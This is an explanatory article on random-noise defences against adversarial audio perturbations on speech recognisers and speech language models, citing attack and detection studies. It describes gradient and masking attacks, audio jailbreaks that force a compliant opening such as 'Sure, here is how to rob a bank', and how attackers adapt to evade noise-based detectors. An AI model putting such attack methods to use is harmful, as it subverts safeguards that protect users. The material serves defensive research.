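# Random noise as a defence against adversarial attacks on speech models

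## What is an adversarial attack on a speech model, and what does the noise defence do?

In an adversarial attack on a speech model, someone alters a recording by amounts a listener may not notice, computing the changes so that the model transcribes the wrong words or answers a request it should refuse. One of the simplest defences is to add a little random noise to every recording before the model processes it, which often stops the changes from working. The noise also makes unaltered speech harder to transcribe, and an attacker who expects it can prepare for it. Most of the debate about this defence is therefore about how strong the noise is, how small the attacker's changes are, and how many errors each causes.

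### From sound to text, or to an answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers (samples), each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. Speech models mostly work at 16,000 samples a second, so a five-second clip, the running example here, holds 80,000. The example clip has a root-mean-square amplitude (the square root of the average squared sample) of 0.05, a plausible level for read speech.

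A speech recogniser turns that list into text. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's openly released recogniser, does this. Whisper measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window of sound, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats, so the example clip becomes roughly 500 columns of 80 numbers. A neural network called the encoder converts the columns into an internal representation. Another network, the decoder, then produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

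Older recognisers differ mainly in the second half. DeepSpeech, the target of the best-known early attack, gives a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol in each frame, at 50 frames per second. A decoding rule merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so "h h e l l – l o" becomes "hello" (the dash is a blank).

Speech language models go further and answer what the speaker said. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) sets out a generic design in which an adapter converts a speech encoder's output into the kind of vectors that a language model normally gets for written words. The language model processes these vectors together with a text prompt. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from models custom-built for one task towards general ones of this sort.

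Engineers train all these networks by calculating gradients, which measure how the output would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and extend the same calculation to the recording, to find how the output would change if any one of its 80,000 samples changed slightly.

### What the attacker adds

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is another list of 80,000 numbers, all small, which the attacker adds to the recording x sample by sample. The model then receives x + δ. Researchers mostly measure the size of δ in one of two ways. The max-norm is the largest change to any single sample. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and one can compute it for speech as well: the example clip has length 0.05 × √80,000, or about 14.1. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two lengths on a logarithmic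 scale:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖) decibels

Each 20-decibel (dB) increase in SNR makes the addition ten times shorter relative to the speech, and so quieter. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, reckon people would typically struggle to hear an addition when the SNR is above 20 to 25 dB. At 35 dB the perturbation is 56 times shorter than the speech, so its length is about 0.25 for the example clip. If spread evenly, it changes each sample by 0.0009.

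An adversarial perturbation can do more harm to a speech model than much louder random noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared such perturbations with white noise (an independent random value for every sample) on Whisper. They measured word error rate (WER), which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. White noise as loud as the speech raised the WER of one of the smaller English models from 3% to 65%, while a perturbation 35 dB quieter than the speech raised it to 93%. The largest Whisper model had lower error rates, at 33% with the white noise and 45% with the perturbation.

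An untargeted attack uses δ to ruin the transcript, no matter which wrong words result. This is enough for someone uploading hateful speech to a platform that screens audio by transcribing it. A targeted attack has to produce a particular phrase, such as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and usually needs a somewhat larger δ.

A jailbreak gets a speech language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) treated this as a targeted attack whose target is the opening of a compliant answer. For a spoken question about robbing a bank, the target was "Sure, here is how to rob a bank". A model that starts its answer this way tends to continue complying with the request.

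(Computed perturbations are only one route to a jailbreak. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, also list attacks on the wording of a request, on the manner of speaking and on the model's internal representations. In their tests on ten open models, wrapping a harmful request in a story got an unsafe answer 38% of the time, with no perturbation at all. There is nothing in such a recording for added noise to spoil, except the words.)

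Attacks also depend on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with Whisper. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and see the output, so they must either estimate the gradients from many queries or compute the perturbation on another model and hope it works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks often fail. Peri and colleagues succeeded with about 90% of their white-box jailbreaks and 10% of their transferred ones. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) took targeted attacks made for each of two recognisers and tried them on the other. Essentially none of the attacker's words appeared in the transcripts, although the attacks still wrecked the transcripts in one direction. Research on the noise defence mostly assumes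 a white-box attacker, since that is the hardest to stop.

### The attacks that became standard tests

Projected gradient descent (PGD) came to speech from research on image classifiers. The attacker fixes a limit ε on the size of δ and looks for the perturbation within it that does the most damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y the true transcript and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker computes the gradient of L, shifts the samples a small step in the direction that raises L, shrinks δ if it exceeds the limit (the "projection"), and repeats. To make the model output a chosen phrase, the attacker replaces y with that phrase and lowers L instead. Olivier and Raj ran 200 such steps per recording on Whisper, which took about two minutes for the second-largest model.

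PGD works within whatever size limit it has. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, introduced looks for the smallest perturbation that still does the job:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t) subject to a cap on the loudness of δ

The loss ℓ falls as the transcript approaches the target phrase t, and the constant c sets the weight given to success relative to quietness. Whenever the search finds a δ that works, the attacker lowers the cap on its loudness and resumes, until the search fails. The best earlier targeted attack on a neural recogniser could only produce phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong phrases at random for each, and got DeepSpeech to output every phrase exactly. The perturbations were on average 31 dB quieter than the speech, and each perturbation took about an hour to compute on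 one graphics card. They also got DeepSpeech to transcribe five-second clips of classical music as speech, and to output nothing when given speech.

Their decibel figures compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech, whereas the SNR formula above compares Euclidean lengths. Speech has tall peaks, so the two measures can differ a lot for the same file.

Listeners could still hear this attack if they paid attention, so the next step was to hide it. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to decide which sounds to discard. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the hearing thresholds from MP3 to concentrate their perturbation in the parts of the spectrum where people would barely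 hear it. Their attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases against Kaldi, a widely used toolkit that combines a neural network with an older style of word search, and no listener in their study made out the hidden command.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues first found a small perturbation much as Carlini and Wagner had, then dropped the limit on its size and penalised only the energy that rose above the masking threshold. All 1,000 of their attacks on Google's Lingvo recogniser produced the full target sentence. When asked whether a clip contained any background noise, listeners said yes for 23% of these clips, 19% of untouched clips and 66% of clips made by Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method. These perturbations are harder to hear but no smaller, since, as Olivier and Raj point out, they do not improve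 on the SNR of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The 2018 attack and the inaudible version by Qin and colleagues both worked on files fed straight into the recogniser, but failed once the sound had passed through a real or simulated room. *Imperio* (2019) overcame this by simulating many different rooms while computing the perturbation. The result survived playback through a loudspeaker, even in rooms the attackers knew nothing about. The older attacks are still the usual benchmarks. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tested their defence for recognisers, including Whisper, against the Carlini-Wagner and masking attacks.

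### What the defender adds

The noise defence replaces the model's output f(x) with

f(x + η), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The defender adds a random number to each sample of the recording, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The only setting the defender has to choose is σ, the noise level. If an attacker has already added a perturbation δ to the recording x, the model receives x + δ + η, where η is the defender's noise. The defender does not need to know whether the recording has been attacked, or to change the model.

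The noise defence is about as old as the attacks. Carlini and Wagner noticed that random noise made their own attack fail, even when the noise was too weak to disrupt the transcription of normal recordings. Their attack was static, meaning that it was computed against the undefended model and then played to the defended one. An adaptive attack takes the noise into account, most often by averaging gradients over many random samples of it.

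For the example clip, noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 0.01 × √80,000 ≈ 2.8. This is a fifth of the speech's length, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 · log₁₀(5) ≈ 14 dB. The table compares this noise with some other additions to the same clip.

| Added to the example clip | SNR | Euclidean length | Typical change per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 8 dB | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 14 dB | 2.8 | 0.01 |
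| Perturbation at the edge of hearing | 25 dB | 0.80 | 0.0028 |
| Perturbation of a typical attack | 35 dB | 0.25 | 0.0009 |

So the defender's noise is about eleven times as long as a 35 dB attack, and plainly audible. That need not bother anyone, since only the model has to work with it. Olivier and Raj put their lower noise level at 10 to 14 dB for the vast majority of utterances, which places the example clip at the loud end of their range. (The running text of their paper gives the noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2, but the tables have 0.01 and 0.02, and only those fit the decibels.)

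Here, "noise defence" means running the model once on one noisy copy of the recording. Because the noise is random, the same recording can give a different transcript next time. Randomized smoothing takes more compute because it runs the model on many noisy copies and combines the results. For a classifier with a few labels, this is a majority vote, and it can support a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the combined output provably does not change. Such a vote works poorly for whole sentences. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they voted word by word, usually over 16 copies.

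Papers use these names inconsistently. Żelasko and colleagues call a single noisy pass randomized smoothing, while Peri and colleagues call it time-domain noise flooding and describe it as a simplified form of smoothing that runs the model only once.

### What to measure

Żelasko and colleagues report three error rates, because a defence can do well on one and badly on another. Clean error measures how much the transcript differs from the true words when there is no attack. Ground-truth error measures the same difference under attack. Target error measures how much the transcript under attack differs from the phrase the attacker wanted, so a high target error is good for the defender.

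All three are word error rates. If the speaker says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the recogniser writes "turn of the chicken lights please", it has made two substitutions and one insertion against five spoken words, which is an error rate of 60%. Enough insertions will take the rate past 100%. The rate also counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and formatting cut it by up to half on some test sets, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

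Results for DeepSpeech 2, a later version of the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, show why a single error rate isn't enough to judge the defence. Under the masking attack with no defence, Żelasko and colleagues measured a target error of 5%, so the attacker got nearly every word of the chosen phrase. Noise at σ = 0.01 raised the target error to 80%, so the attacker lost most of that phrase. But the ground-truth error fell only from 102% to 99%, which still left the user without a usable transcript. The noise also raised the error on clean audio from 11% to 21%.

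For jailbreaks, the counterpart of target error is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. Even without any attack, Feng and colleagues got unsafe answers to 7% of the harmful requests they spoke aloud. To measure performance on clean inputs, they count how often a model refuses harmless requests.

The Carlini-Wagner attack can keep enlarging δ until it works, so its success rate means little and the useful measure is the SNR at which it succeeds. Olivier and Raj measured 27 dB against an undefended DeepSpeech 2. The further a defence lowers this SNR, the louder the perturbation has to be.

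## Why can random noise stop an attack that was carefully computed?

A perturbation works through its direction, and random noise has very little effect along any one direction. This holds even for noise at σ = 0.01, which in the example clip is about eleven times as long as a 35 dB perturbation. The usual explanation, that the noise drowns the perturbation out, sounds plausible given that difference in length, but it overlooks direction. Dong, Yan and Wang (2021) give this explanation in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, arguing that once the noise is about as strong as the perturbation, the sum of the two is ordinary noise and no longer pushes the model towards the attacker's phrase.

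### Noise does not cancel the perturbation

The perturbation δ is a single direction in a space with 80,000 dimensions, one for each sample. To cancel it, the noise η would have to contain a large piece of −δ. The part of the noise that lies along δ is

η · δ / ‖δ‖

The noise's component along δ is a weighted sum of 80,000 independent normal variables. The squares of the weights add up to one, so the sum is also normal with standard deviation σ, however long the recording is. For the example clip, this component has a typical size of 0.01, while δ has length 0.25. The noise therefore changes the perturbation's size along δ by about 1/25, and is equally likely to strengthen or weaken it. Nearly all of the noise's length of 2.8 is at right angles to δ.

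The same arithmetic helps to explain why ordinary speech tolerates noise. The noise also has a component of only about 0.01 along the direction that would harm the transcript most. An attacker could match that with a perturbation 63 dB quieter than the speech. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves more generally that a classifier resists random noise in high dimensions if the boundary between its labels curves only gently, even when a small computed perturbation can fool it. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) likewise shows that random noise is very unlikely to align with the harmful directions near a locally flat boundary.

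A more careful version of the drowning-out argument is that noisy copies of the clean clip and noisy copies of the attacked clip look alike, so that no model could treat them differently. The copies form two clouds, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. The centres are 0.25 apart, which is 25σ. Suppose a perfect judge knows both x and δ, and has to tell which cloud a noisy copy came from. The judge errs with probability

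Φ(−‖δ‖ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. Here that is Φ(−12.5), or less than one in 10³⁵. To raise the judge's error rate to just 16%, the defender would need σ = 0.125, and the noise would then be two and a half times as long as the speech. So at σ = 0.01 the attack is still there in every noisy copy, and a model could in principle go on producing the attacker's phrase.

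(For much smaller perturbations the argument does work. At a length of 2σ, which is 57 dB below the speech, the judge errs 16% of the time. Proofs about randomized smoothing rely on this kind of overlap.)

### Noise changes how the model responds

Since the perturbation survives the noise almost intact, the explanation must lie in how the model responds to it. Let ℓ(z) be the attacker's loss for a recording z, and g(z) its gradient. For a small perturbation,

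without noise: ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g(x) · δ

with noise: ℓ(x + η + δ) ≈ ℓ(x + η) + g(x + η) · δ

The attacker chose δ to make g(x) · δ as negative as possible by pointing it opposite to g(x). The noise doesn't change δ, but it replaces g(x) with g(x + η), the gradient at a recording the attacker never examined. If the gradient keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees, δ lowers the loss by only half as much, and at 90 degrees it doesn't lower the loss at all. In 80,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles, with a typical cosine of 1/√80,000, or about 0.0035.

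How far the gradient turns depends on the curvature of the loss:

g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + Hη

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss had no curvature, H would be zero, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and noise at σ = 0.01 would remove almost none of a 35 dB perturbation's effect. With curvature, the noise's full length matters, including the part at right angles to δ, because the noise moves the input eleven times further from x than the perturbation does. This may be why the drowning-out explanation gives a reasonable rule of thumb for how loud the noise has to be, even though it gets the mechanism wrong.

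Speech models are likely to have strong curvature because recognisers usually take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, which makes them very sensitive to changes in quiet bands. Suppose the speech in a band is only as loud as the perturbation. If the two are in phase, the perturbation doubles the amplitude and quadruples the energy. After the defender adds noise at σ = 0.01, the same perturbation typically changes the band's energy by a fifth at most, and the noise determines whether the energy rises or falls. The noise therefore drowns out the model's response to the perturbation in such bands, but hardly changes the response where the speech is much louder than the noise.

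### The attack stops as soon as it works

Attackers want quiet perturbations, so methods like the Carlini-Wagner attack keep shrinking them until they barely succeed. This leaves little margin, so noise can stop the attack by weakening the perturbation's effect slightly. In a refined version, Carlini and Wagner also used a loss that reaches zero for each letter once the target letter is more probable than any other, so making that letter more certain doesn't reduce the loss further. This made the perturbations 7 dB quieter on average, but also more fragile. They worked reliably only against a decoder that picks the most probable letter in each frame. A decoder that compares several candidate transcripts often produced a phrase close to the target but not identical to it.

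To produce an exact phrase, the attack must also get every letter right. Suppose the target has 25 letters and each depends on its own fifth of a second of the example clip. If the perturbation is spread evenly, each stretch contains a piece of δ with length 0.25/√25 = 0.05. The noise along that piece is still about 0.01, so it changes the push on each letter by about 1/5, compared with 1/25 for δ as a whole. That is too little to change a letter the attack has secured by a wide margin, but enough to change one it has secured by a narrow margin.

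### How well supported the explanation is

The geometric part of the explanation follows from arithmetic, and stopping early is part of how the attacks work. There is good evidence that curvature explains much of the rest for images, but for speech this is partly an inference.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) made the most direct measurements, in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. They expanded an image classifier's output around an input, as above, and measured the gradient and the Hessian at clean and attacked images. The Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure the curvature, were on average about ten times higher at the attacked images. For 99% of clean images, the label the model chose had the smallest gradient of all the labels, which suggests a stable choice. This was true of only 1% of attacked images. They attribute this instability to the optimisation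 that produces the attacks.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern by measuring the curvature of the boundary itself. The boundary curved more between an image and its attacked version than between two ordinary images.

For speech the evidence is less direct. Carlini and Wagner measured the loss along the direction given by the signs of the gradient at x. At first it fell faster than along the line to a working attack, but it soon levelled off, still much too high to produce the target phrase. So the gradient at one recording is a poor guide even a short distance away, and the formulas above show what changes, but not by how much.

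Carlini and Wagner also designed a version of the attack to withstand noise about as loud as their usual perturbations. If the loss had no curvature, raising the perturbation's amplitude by a few per cent should have been enough. Their new perturbation was about 10 dB louder than usual, or three times the amplitude. A better search might have found a quieter one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that curvature matters a great deal.

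### Tests on attacks that did not expect noise

Carlini and Wagner observed that small amounts of noise break their attack. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) supports this, reporting that most of their examples stop producing the target phrase when noise too quiet to hear is added.

Dong and colleagues tested this at several noise levels, using the Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech with recordings from three speech collections. They measured how much of the original transcript remained after they added noise. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed the attacked recording as "this is an adversarial example". After they added noise, it transcribed the recording as "he had regark suting greacy watch water all yer", a garbled version of what the speaker had said.

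The attack weakened abruptly as the noise intensity rose. At an intensity of 10, between 79% and 96% of the attacker's phrase remained, depending on the collection. At 50, nothing remained in two collections and 12% remained in the third. If the unit is one step on the usual 16-bit scale, where full amplitude is 32,768, the typical sample change in the 35 dB example is about 30, which is between these two intensities. Gaussian noise at 50 removed the attacker's phrase in all three collections. Transcripts of clean recordings stayed 83% to 97% the same.

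Dong and colleagues also attacked a keyword spotter, a model that picks one word from a short list.

| Intensity of Gaussian noise | Attacks that still worked | Clean words recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 42.6% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 11.6% | 93.2% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 92.6% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 86.0% |

These attacks came from a genetic algorithm, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes to a recording, keeps and recombines the ones that raise the score of the target word, and stops once the model outputs that word. Noise breaks these attacks too, so fitting to a gradient can't be the only reason a perturbation fails. Gradient-based and genetic attacks both tune the perturbation to the model's behaviour around one recording, and both can stop as soon as it works.

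Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, tested how loud the noise has to be relative to the perturbation. They attacked speech language models with a denial-of-service perturbation, which makes the model less likely to end its answer. The model then keeps generating, mostly silence, and ties up the hardware. They computed perturbations for 100 recordings from each of two collections, using 200 steps of PGD and changing no sample by more than 0.0001. The answer reached the 1,024-token limit in 87% of cases on LFM2.5-Audio and 84% on Fun-Audio-Chat. Random noise in place of the perturbation never had this effect.

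They then added random noise to the attacked recordings. The attacks survived small amounts, and gradually weakened once the noise approached the size of the perturbation. The noise level at which they began to weaken differed between models, probably because some perturbations were well below the size limit. In a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, noise the same size as the perturbation typically cancels or reinforces only about 1/√80,000, or 1/283, of it, so an attack that weakens at that level must be losing its effect in some way other than cancellation.

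Changes other than adding random noise can also stop an attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan compared several kinds of noise with several kinds of image compression, and found that changes of the same size restored about the same number of correct labels. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), a filter that removes noise stopped every attack that the researchers had played aloud and recorded on an iPhone, although the original files still worked 70% of the time. Pizarro and colleagues found that even changing the numerical precision of the recogniser's calculations can break an attack.

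The defender's change must be large enough to disturb the attack but small enough for the model to keep working. Dziedzic and Krishnan call this range of sizes the recovery window, and found that it shrinks as the attacker's perturbation grows, until no amount of noise brings back the correct label. They also found such a window in heart recordings, which are one-dimensional signals like speech. There the defence worked for changes with a Euclidean length between 0.7 and 1.6.

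All these results are for attacks computed without the noise, so they show that the perturbations are fragile but not that the model is safe. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which proposed a contest for image classifiers, gives an example of a defence that adds Gaussian noise with one line of code. This defence completely stopped two of the fixed attacks in the contest's warm-up, but the organisers listed it under "uninteresting defenses" because it did not solve the underlying problem.

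### Using the fragility to detect attacks

If a little noise changes the output for an attacked recording more readily than for a clean one, a defender can use that difference to detect attacks. There is evidence of such a difference in images. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment in which random distortions rarely changed the labels of clean images but changed most labels produced by a simple gradient attack.

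Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, used this to detect attacks on a keyword spotter. Their detector runs the model on the recording, adds a little noise and runs the model again. It keeps raising the noise level until the predicted word changes or the noise reaches a maximum. The level at which it stops is the flooding score, and a low score suggests an attack. They also limited the noise to particular frequency bands, since speech, unlike the perturbations, is concentrated in the lower frequencies.

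The genetic algorithm generated 1,800 attacks, of which 1,672 fooled the model. About half of those were used to set the thresholds, and the rest, together with 900 clean recordings, formed the test. Noise across all frequencies caught 93.1% of the attacks (the recall), and 89.8% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (the precision). Noise between 0 and 2,000 Hz caught slightly more attacks (94.5%). Noise between 6,000 and 8,000 Hz did worst, with a recall of 91.5% and a precision of 82.0%. A classifier that combined the scores from five versions of the test reached a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 91.8%.

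That precision depends on a test set in which about half the recordings were attacks. The figures imply that the combined detector flagged about 8% of clean recordings. If one recording in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise about 85 false alarms for every attack it caught.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. Each score can require one run of the model for every noise step below the maximum, and the combined detector needs five scores. Smaller steps give a more precise score but take longer. Clean recordings are the slowest to check because it takes more noise to change the model's prediction, so most of the computation goes to checking ordinary users' recordings.

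Dong and colleagues use a test that needs less computation, with only one extra transcription. They transcribe the recording with and without noise, and flag it if the share of the transcript that changes exceeds a threshold. Measuring the share matters for whole sentences because even a clean sentence rarely gives exactly the same transcript twice under noise. They report detection rates of up to 94%.

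Pizarro and colleagues retested noise flooding on newer recognisers, including Whisper, using 200 attacked and 200 clean English recordings. They measured the chance that the detector would rate a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one; guessing would give 50%. The result ranged from 70% to 91%, depending on the recogniser. Noise flooding took an average of 7.36 seconds to check each recording, while their own detector, which compares transcripts made at three numerical precisions, took 0.08 seconds.

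An attacker who knows that a defence uses noise to detect attacks can prepare for the test. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, measured how much noise changed an image classifier's output for 1,000 images. This perfectly separated clean images from attacks that did not account for the test. They then modified the attack to also minimise the change caused by noise, averaged over random draws. After about 100 steps, the attacked images began to look as stable as clean ones, because the attack had moved them away from the boundary and deeper into the region of the wrong label.

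## How much accuracy on ordinary speech does the noise cost?

The noise defence transcribes a noisy copy of each recording, so it reduces accuracy for every user, including the great majority whom nobody is attacking. A detector only checks whether a recording looks suspicious, so the recogniser can still transcribe the original. On recognisers from around 2020, noise loud enough to disturb an attack doubled or nearly tripled the error rate on clean speech. Large current recognisers lose much less accuracy, at least on clear recordings.

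### Recognisers trained on clean speech

Żelasko and colleagues tested noise at σ = 0.01 on DeepSpeech 2 and on a Transformer, a newer design whose decoder, like Whisper's, produces the transcript token by token. They trained both models on LibriSpeech, which consists of mostly well-recorded audiobooks, and tested them on 100 recordings. The table gives word error rates, and in the last column a high rate is good for the defender.

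| Recogniser | Clean speech | True words under masking attack | Attacker's phrase under masking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, σ = 0.01 | 20.9% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| Transformer | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Transformer, σ = 0.01 | 11.9% | 103.0% | 24.7% |
| Transformer trained on noisy speech, σ = 0.01 | 5.6% | 98.7% | 26.4% |

The usable range of noise levels was narrow. At σ = 0.001 the noise had little effect on either system, and at σ = 0.1 both had error rates of 70% or more on clean speech. For the five-second example clip, these levels correspond to SNRs of 34 dB and −6 dB.

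On DeepSpeech 2, the noise blocked the attacker's phrase but did not recover the speaker's words. That may be good enough for a voice assistant, since a garbled command usually does nothing. It doesn't help a platform that screens transcripts for hateful speech, because the platform needs to know what the speaker said.

On the Transformer, about three quarters of the attacker's words survived the noise. This may have more to do with the attack than with the recogniser. To get a working attack on the Transformer, Żelasko and colleagues initially allowed changes of up to 0.75 per sample, compared with 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2, and describe the resulting perturbations as high in magnitude. Noise at σ = 0.01 would probably do little against a perturbation that loud.

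Another defence in the same tests showed that the speaker's words were still recoverable. A vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from its spectrogram, removed the attacker's phrase completely and lowered the error rate on the true words to 48% for DeepSpeech 2 and 37% for the Transformer. It also reduced accuracy on clean speech less than noise did, with error rates of 14.1% and 5.3%. But the attacker in that test didn't know about the vocoder. When Żelasko and colleagues attacked the vocoder together with a version of DeepSpeech 2 trained on noisy speech, the error rate on the true words was 98%, although the attack still didn't produce the attacker's phrase.

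Against a weak attack, a model can make more errors with the noise defence than without it. Żelasko and colleagues also ran PGD for only seven steps, which was enough to spoil transcripts but not to produce a chosen phrase. When the attack could change each sample by up to 0.001, the Transformer's error rate was 7.9% without the noise and 11.7% with it. Even with a limit ten times higher, the Transformer did better without the noise (22.6% against 33.3%). DeepSpeech 2 was more fragile, so the noise helped it, reducing its error rate from 46.4% to 31.3% at the 0.001 limit.

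Much of the lost accuracy came from adding noise to the input of models that had been trained without it. Żelasko and colleagues retrained both recognisers on recordings with added noise, choosing σ at random between 0 and 0.3. Retraining raised the Transformer's word error rate on clean speech by 1.2 percentage points, to 5.6%, but adding noise at test time no longer raised it measurably. Under the seven-step attack at the higher limit, the retrained Transformer with noise had an error rate of 15.9%, lower than that of the original Transformer without noise. Retraining also helped DeepSpeech 2, but with noise added, its error rate on clean speech was still 14.7%.

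### When more noise makes everything worse

Whisper's training data came from the web and included many noisy recordings, so it should handle added noise better than a recogniser trained only on audiobooks. Olivier and Raj tested the noise defence on Whisper base, one of the smaller models, in their 2022 study of Whisper.

| Noise level | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, 35 dB attack |
|---|---|---|
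| None | 3.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 37.6% |

The protection is substantial here, and most of the true words come back. But going from 0.02 to 0.03 made the transcripts worse both with and without an attack. The reason becomes clearer if one subtracts the errors that the noise causes by itself. At σ = 0.02 the attack adds 26.0 percentage points to the noisy error rate, and at σ = 0.03 it adds 18.7. So the louder noise probably did weaken the attack further, by about 7 points, while adding about 9 points of its own. (Errors don't add up this neatly, since the noise and the attack can spoil the same word, but the direction is probably right.)

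At σ = 0.02, the noise adds 6.2 points to the error rate on clean recordings and removes 54.7 points from the rate on attacked ones, so it lowers the average error rate only if more than about one recording in ten is attacked. For DeepSpeech 2 under the seven-step attack at the 0.001 limit, that threshold is about four in ten. Few services are likely to face attacks at close to those rates, so the case for the defence depends on attacked transcripts doing more harm than ordinary mistakes, which is plausible when an attacker can choose the words.

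The noise lowers accuracy on clean speech by the same amount whatever the attacker does, but it protects less against an attacker who has prepared for it. The better prepared the attacker is, the more common attacks must be before the noise prevents more errors than it causes.

The same conflict appears even in speech denoisers, which take in a noisy recording and output a cleaner one. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four open denoisers with perturbations hidden below the threshold of hearing. Each attack took about an hour of computation. In a listening test on three of the denoisers, 15 audio and multimedia researchers could understand the attacked input reasonably well but could make out almost nothing in the output.

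Schwarzer and colleagues tested the defence by adding Gaussian noise to attacked recordings and measuring how much the denoisers changed their STOI, a computed score for speech intelligibility. The denoisers raised this score by about 0.044 on average without an attack, but lowered it under attack. The noise undid only part of this damage, and only when it was loud enough to harm the denoisers' normal performance. The attack did not account for the noise, and the researchers expect that an attacker who adapted to it would get round the defence.

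### What white noise does to current recognisers

Recognisers have improved greatly since the tests on DeepSpeech 2, and the best evidence of how much less accuracy they now lose to added noise comes from benchmarks unrelated to attacks. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) added white noise to recordings at SNRs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB and measured how much each recogniser's error rate rose. They weighted the results by how badly the noise degraded the sound, so the scores are useful for comparing recognisers but are not percentage-point increases in error rate.

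| Recogniser | Clean error rate on LibriSpeech | White-noise score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 3.5 |
| Whisper small | 4.3% | 5.4 |
| Whisper base | 5.9% | 11.0 |
| Whisper tiny | 8.2% | 17.4 |
| DeepSpeech | 15.1% | 28.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 3.7% | 36.4 |

Parakeet, a family of recognisers from the chip company Nvidia, lost about a sixteenth as much accuracy as DeepSpeech. Size affects the loss within the Whisper family, and training data also matters. The version of wav2vec 2.0 in the table, which was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, is about as accurate as the large Whisper model on clean speech but lost ten times as much accuracy when white noise was added. A recogniser with a low error rate on clean recordings may therefore still lose too much accuracy for the noise defence to be practical.

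A model that tolerates random noise well can still be vulnerable to attack. Parakeet tolerates the defender's noise much better than a large wav2vec 2.0 model does, but it seems to need the defence more. In the same benchmark, PGD attacks raised Parakeet's error rate by 69 points, compared with 31 points for the wav2vec 2.0 model, averaged over SNRs from 10 to 40 dB and two collections of recordings.

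*Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) tested Whisper on LibriTTS, another set of clean audiobook recordings. White noise as loud as the speech (0 dB) raised the error rate from 4.2% to 15.3% for Whisper large-v3 and from 4.7% to 27.7% for Whisper small. That noise level, which is σ = 0.05 for the example clip, is much louder than the defence would normally use. In *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios* (2026), Whisper large-v3 was slightly more accurate on clean sound than a recogniser that also used synthetic video of the speaker, but less accurate in loud white noise.

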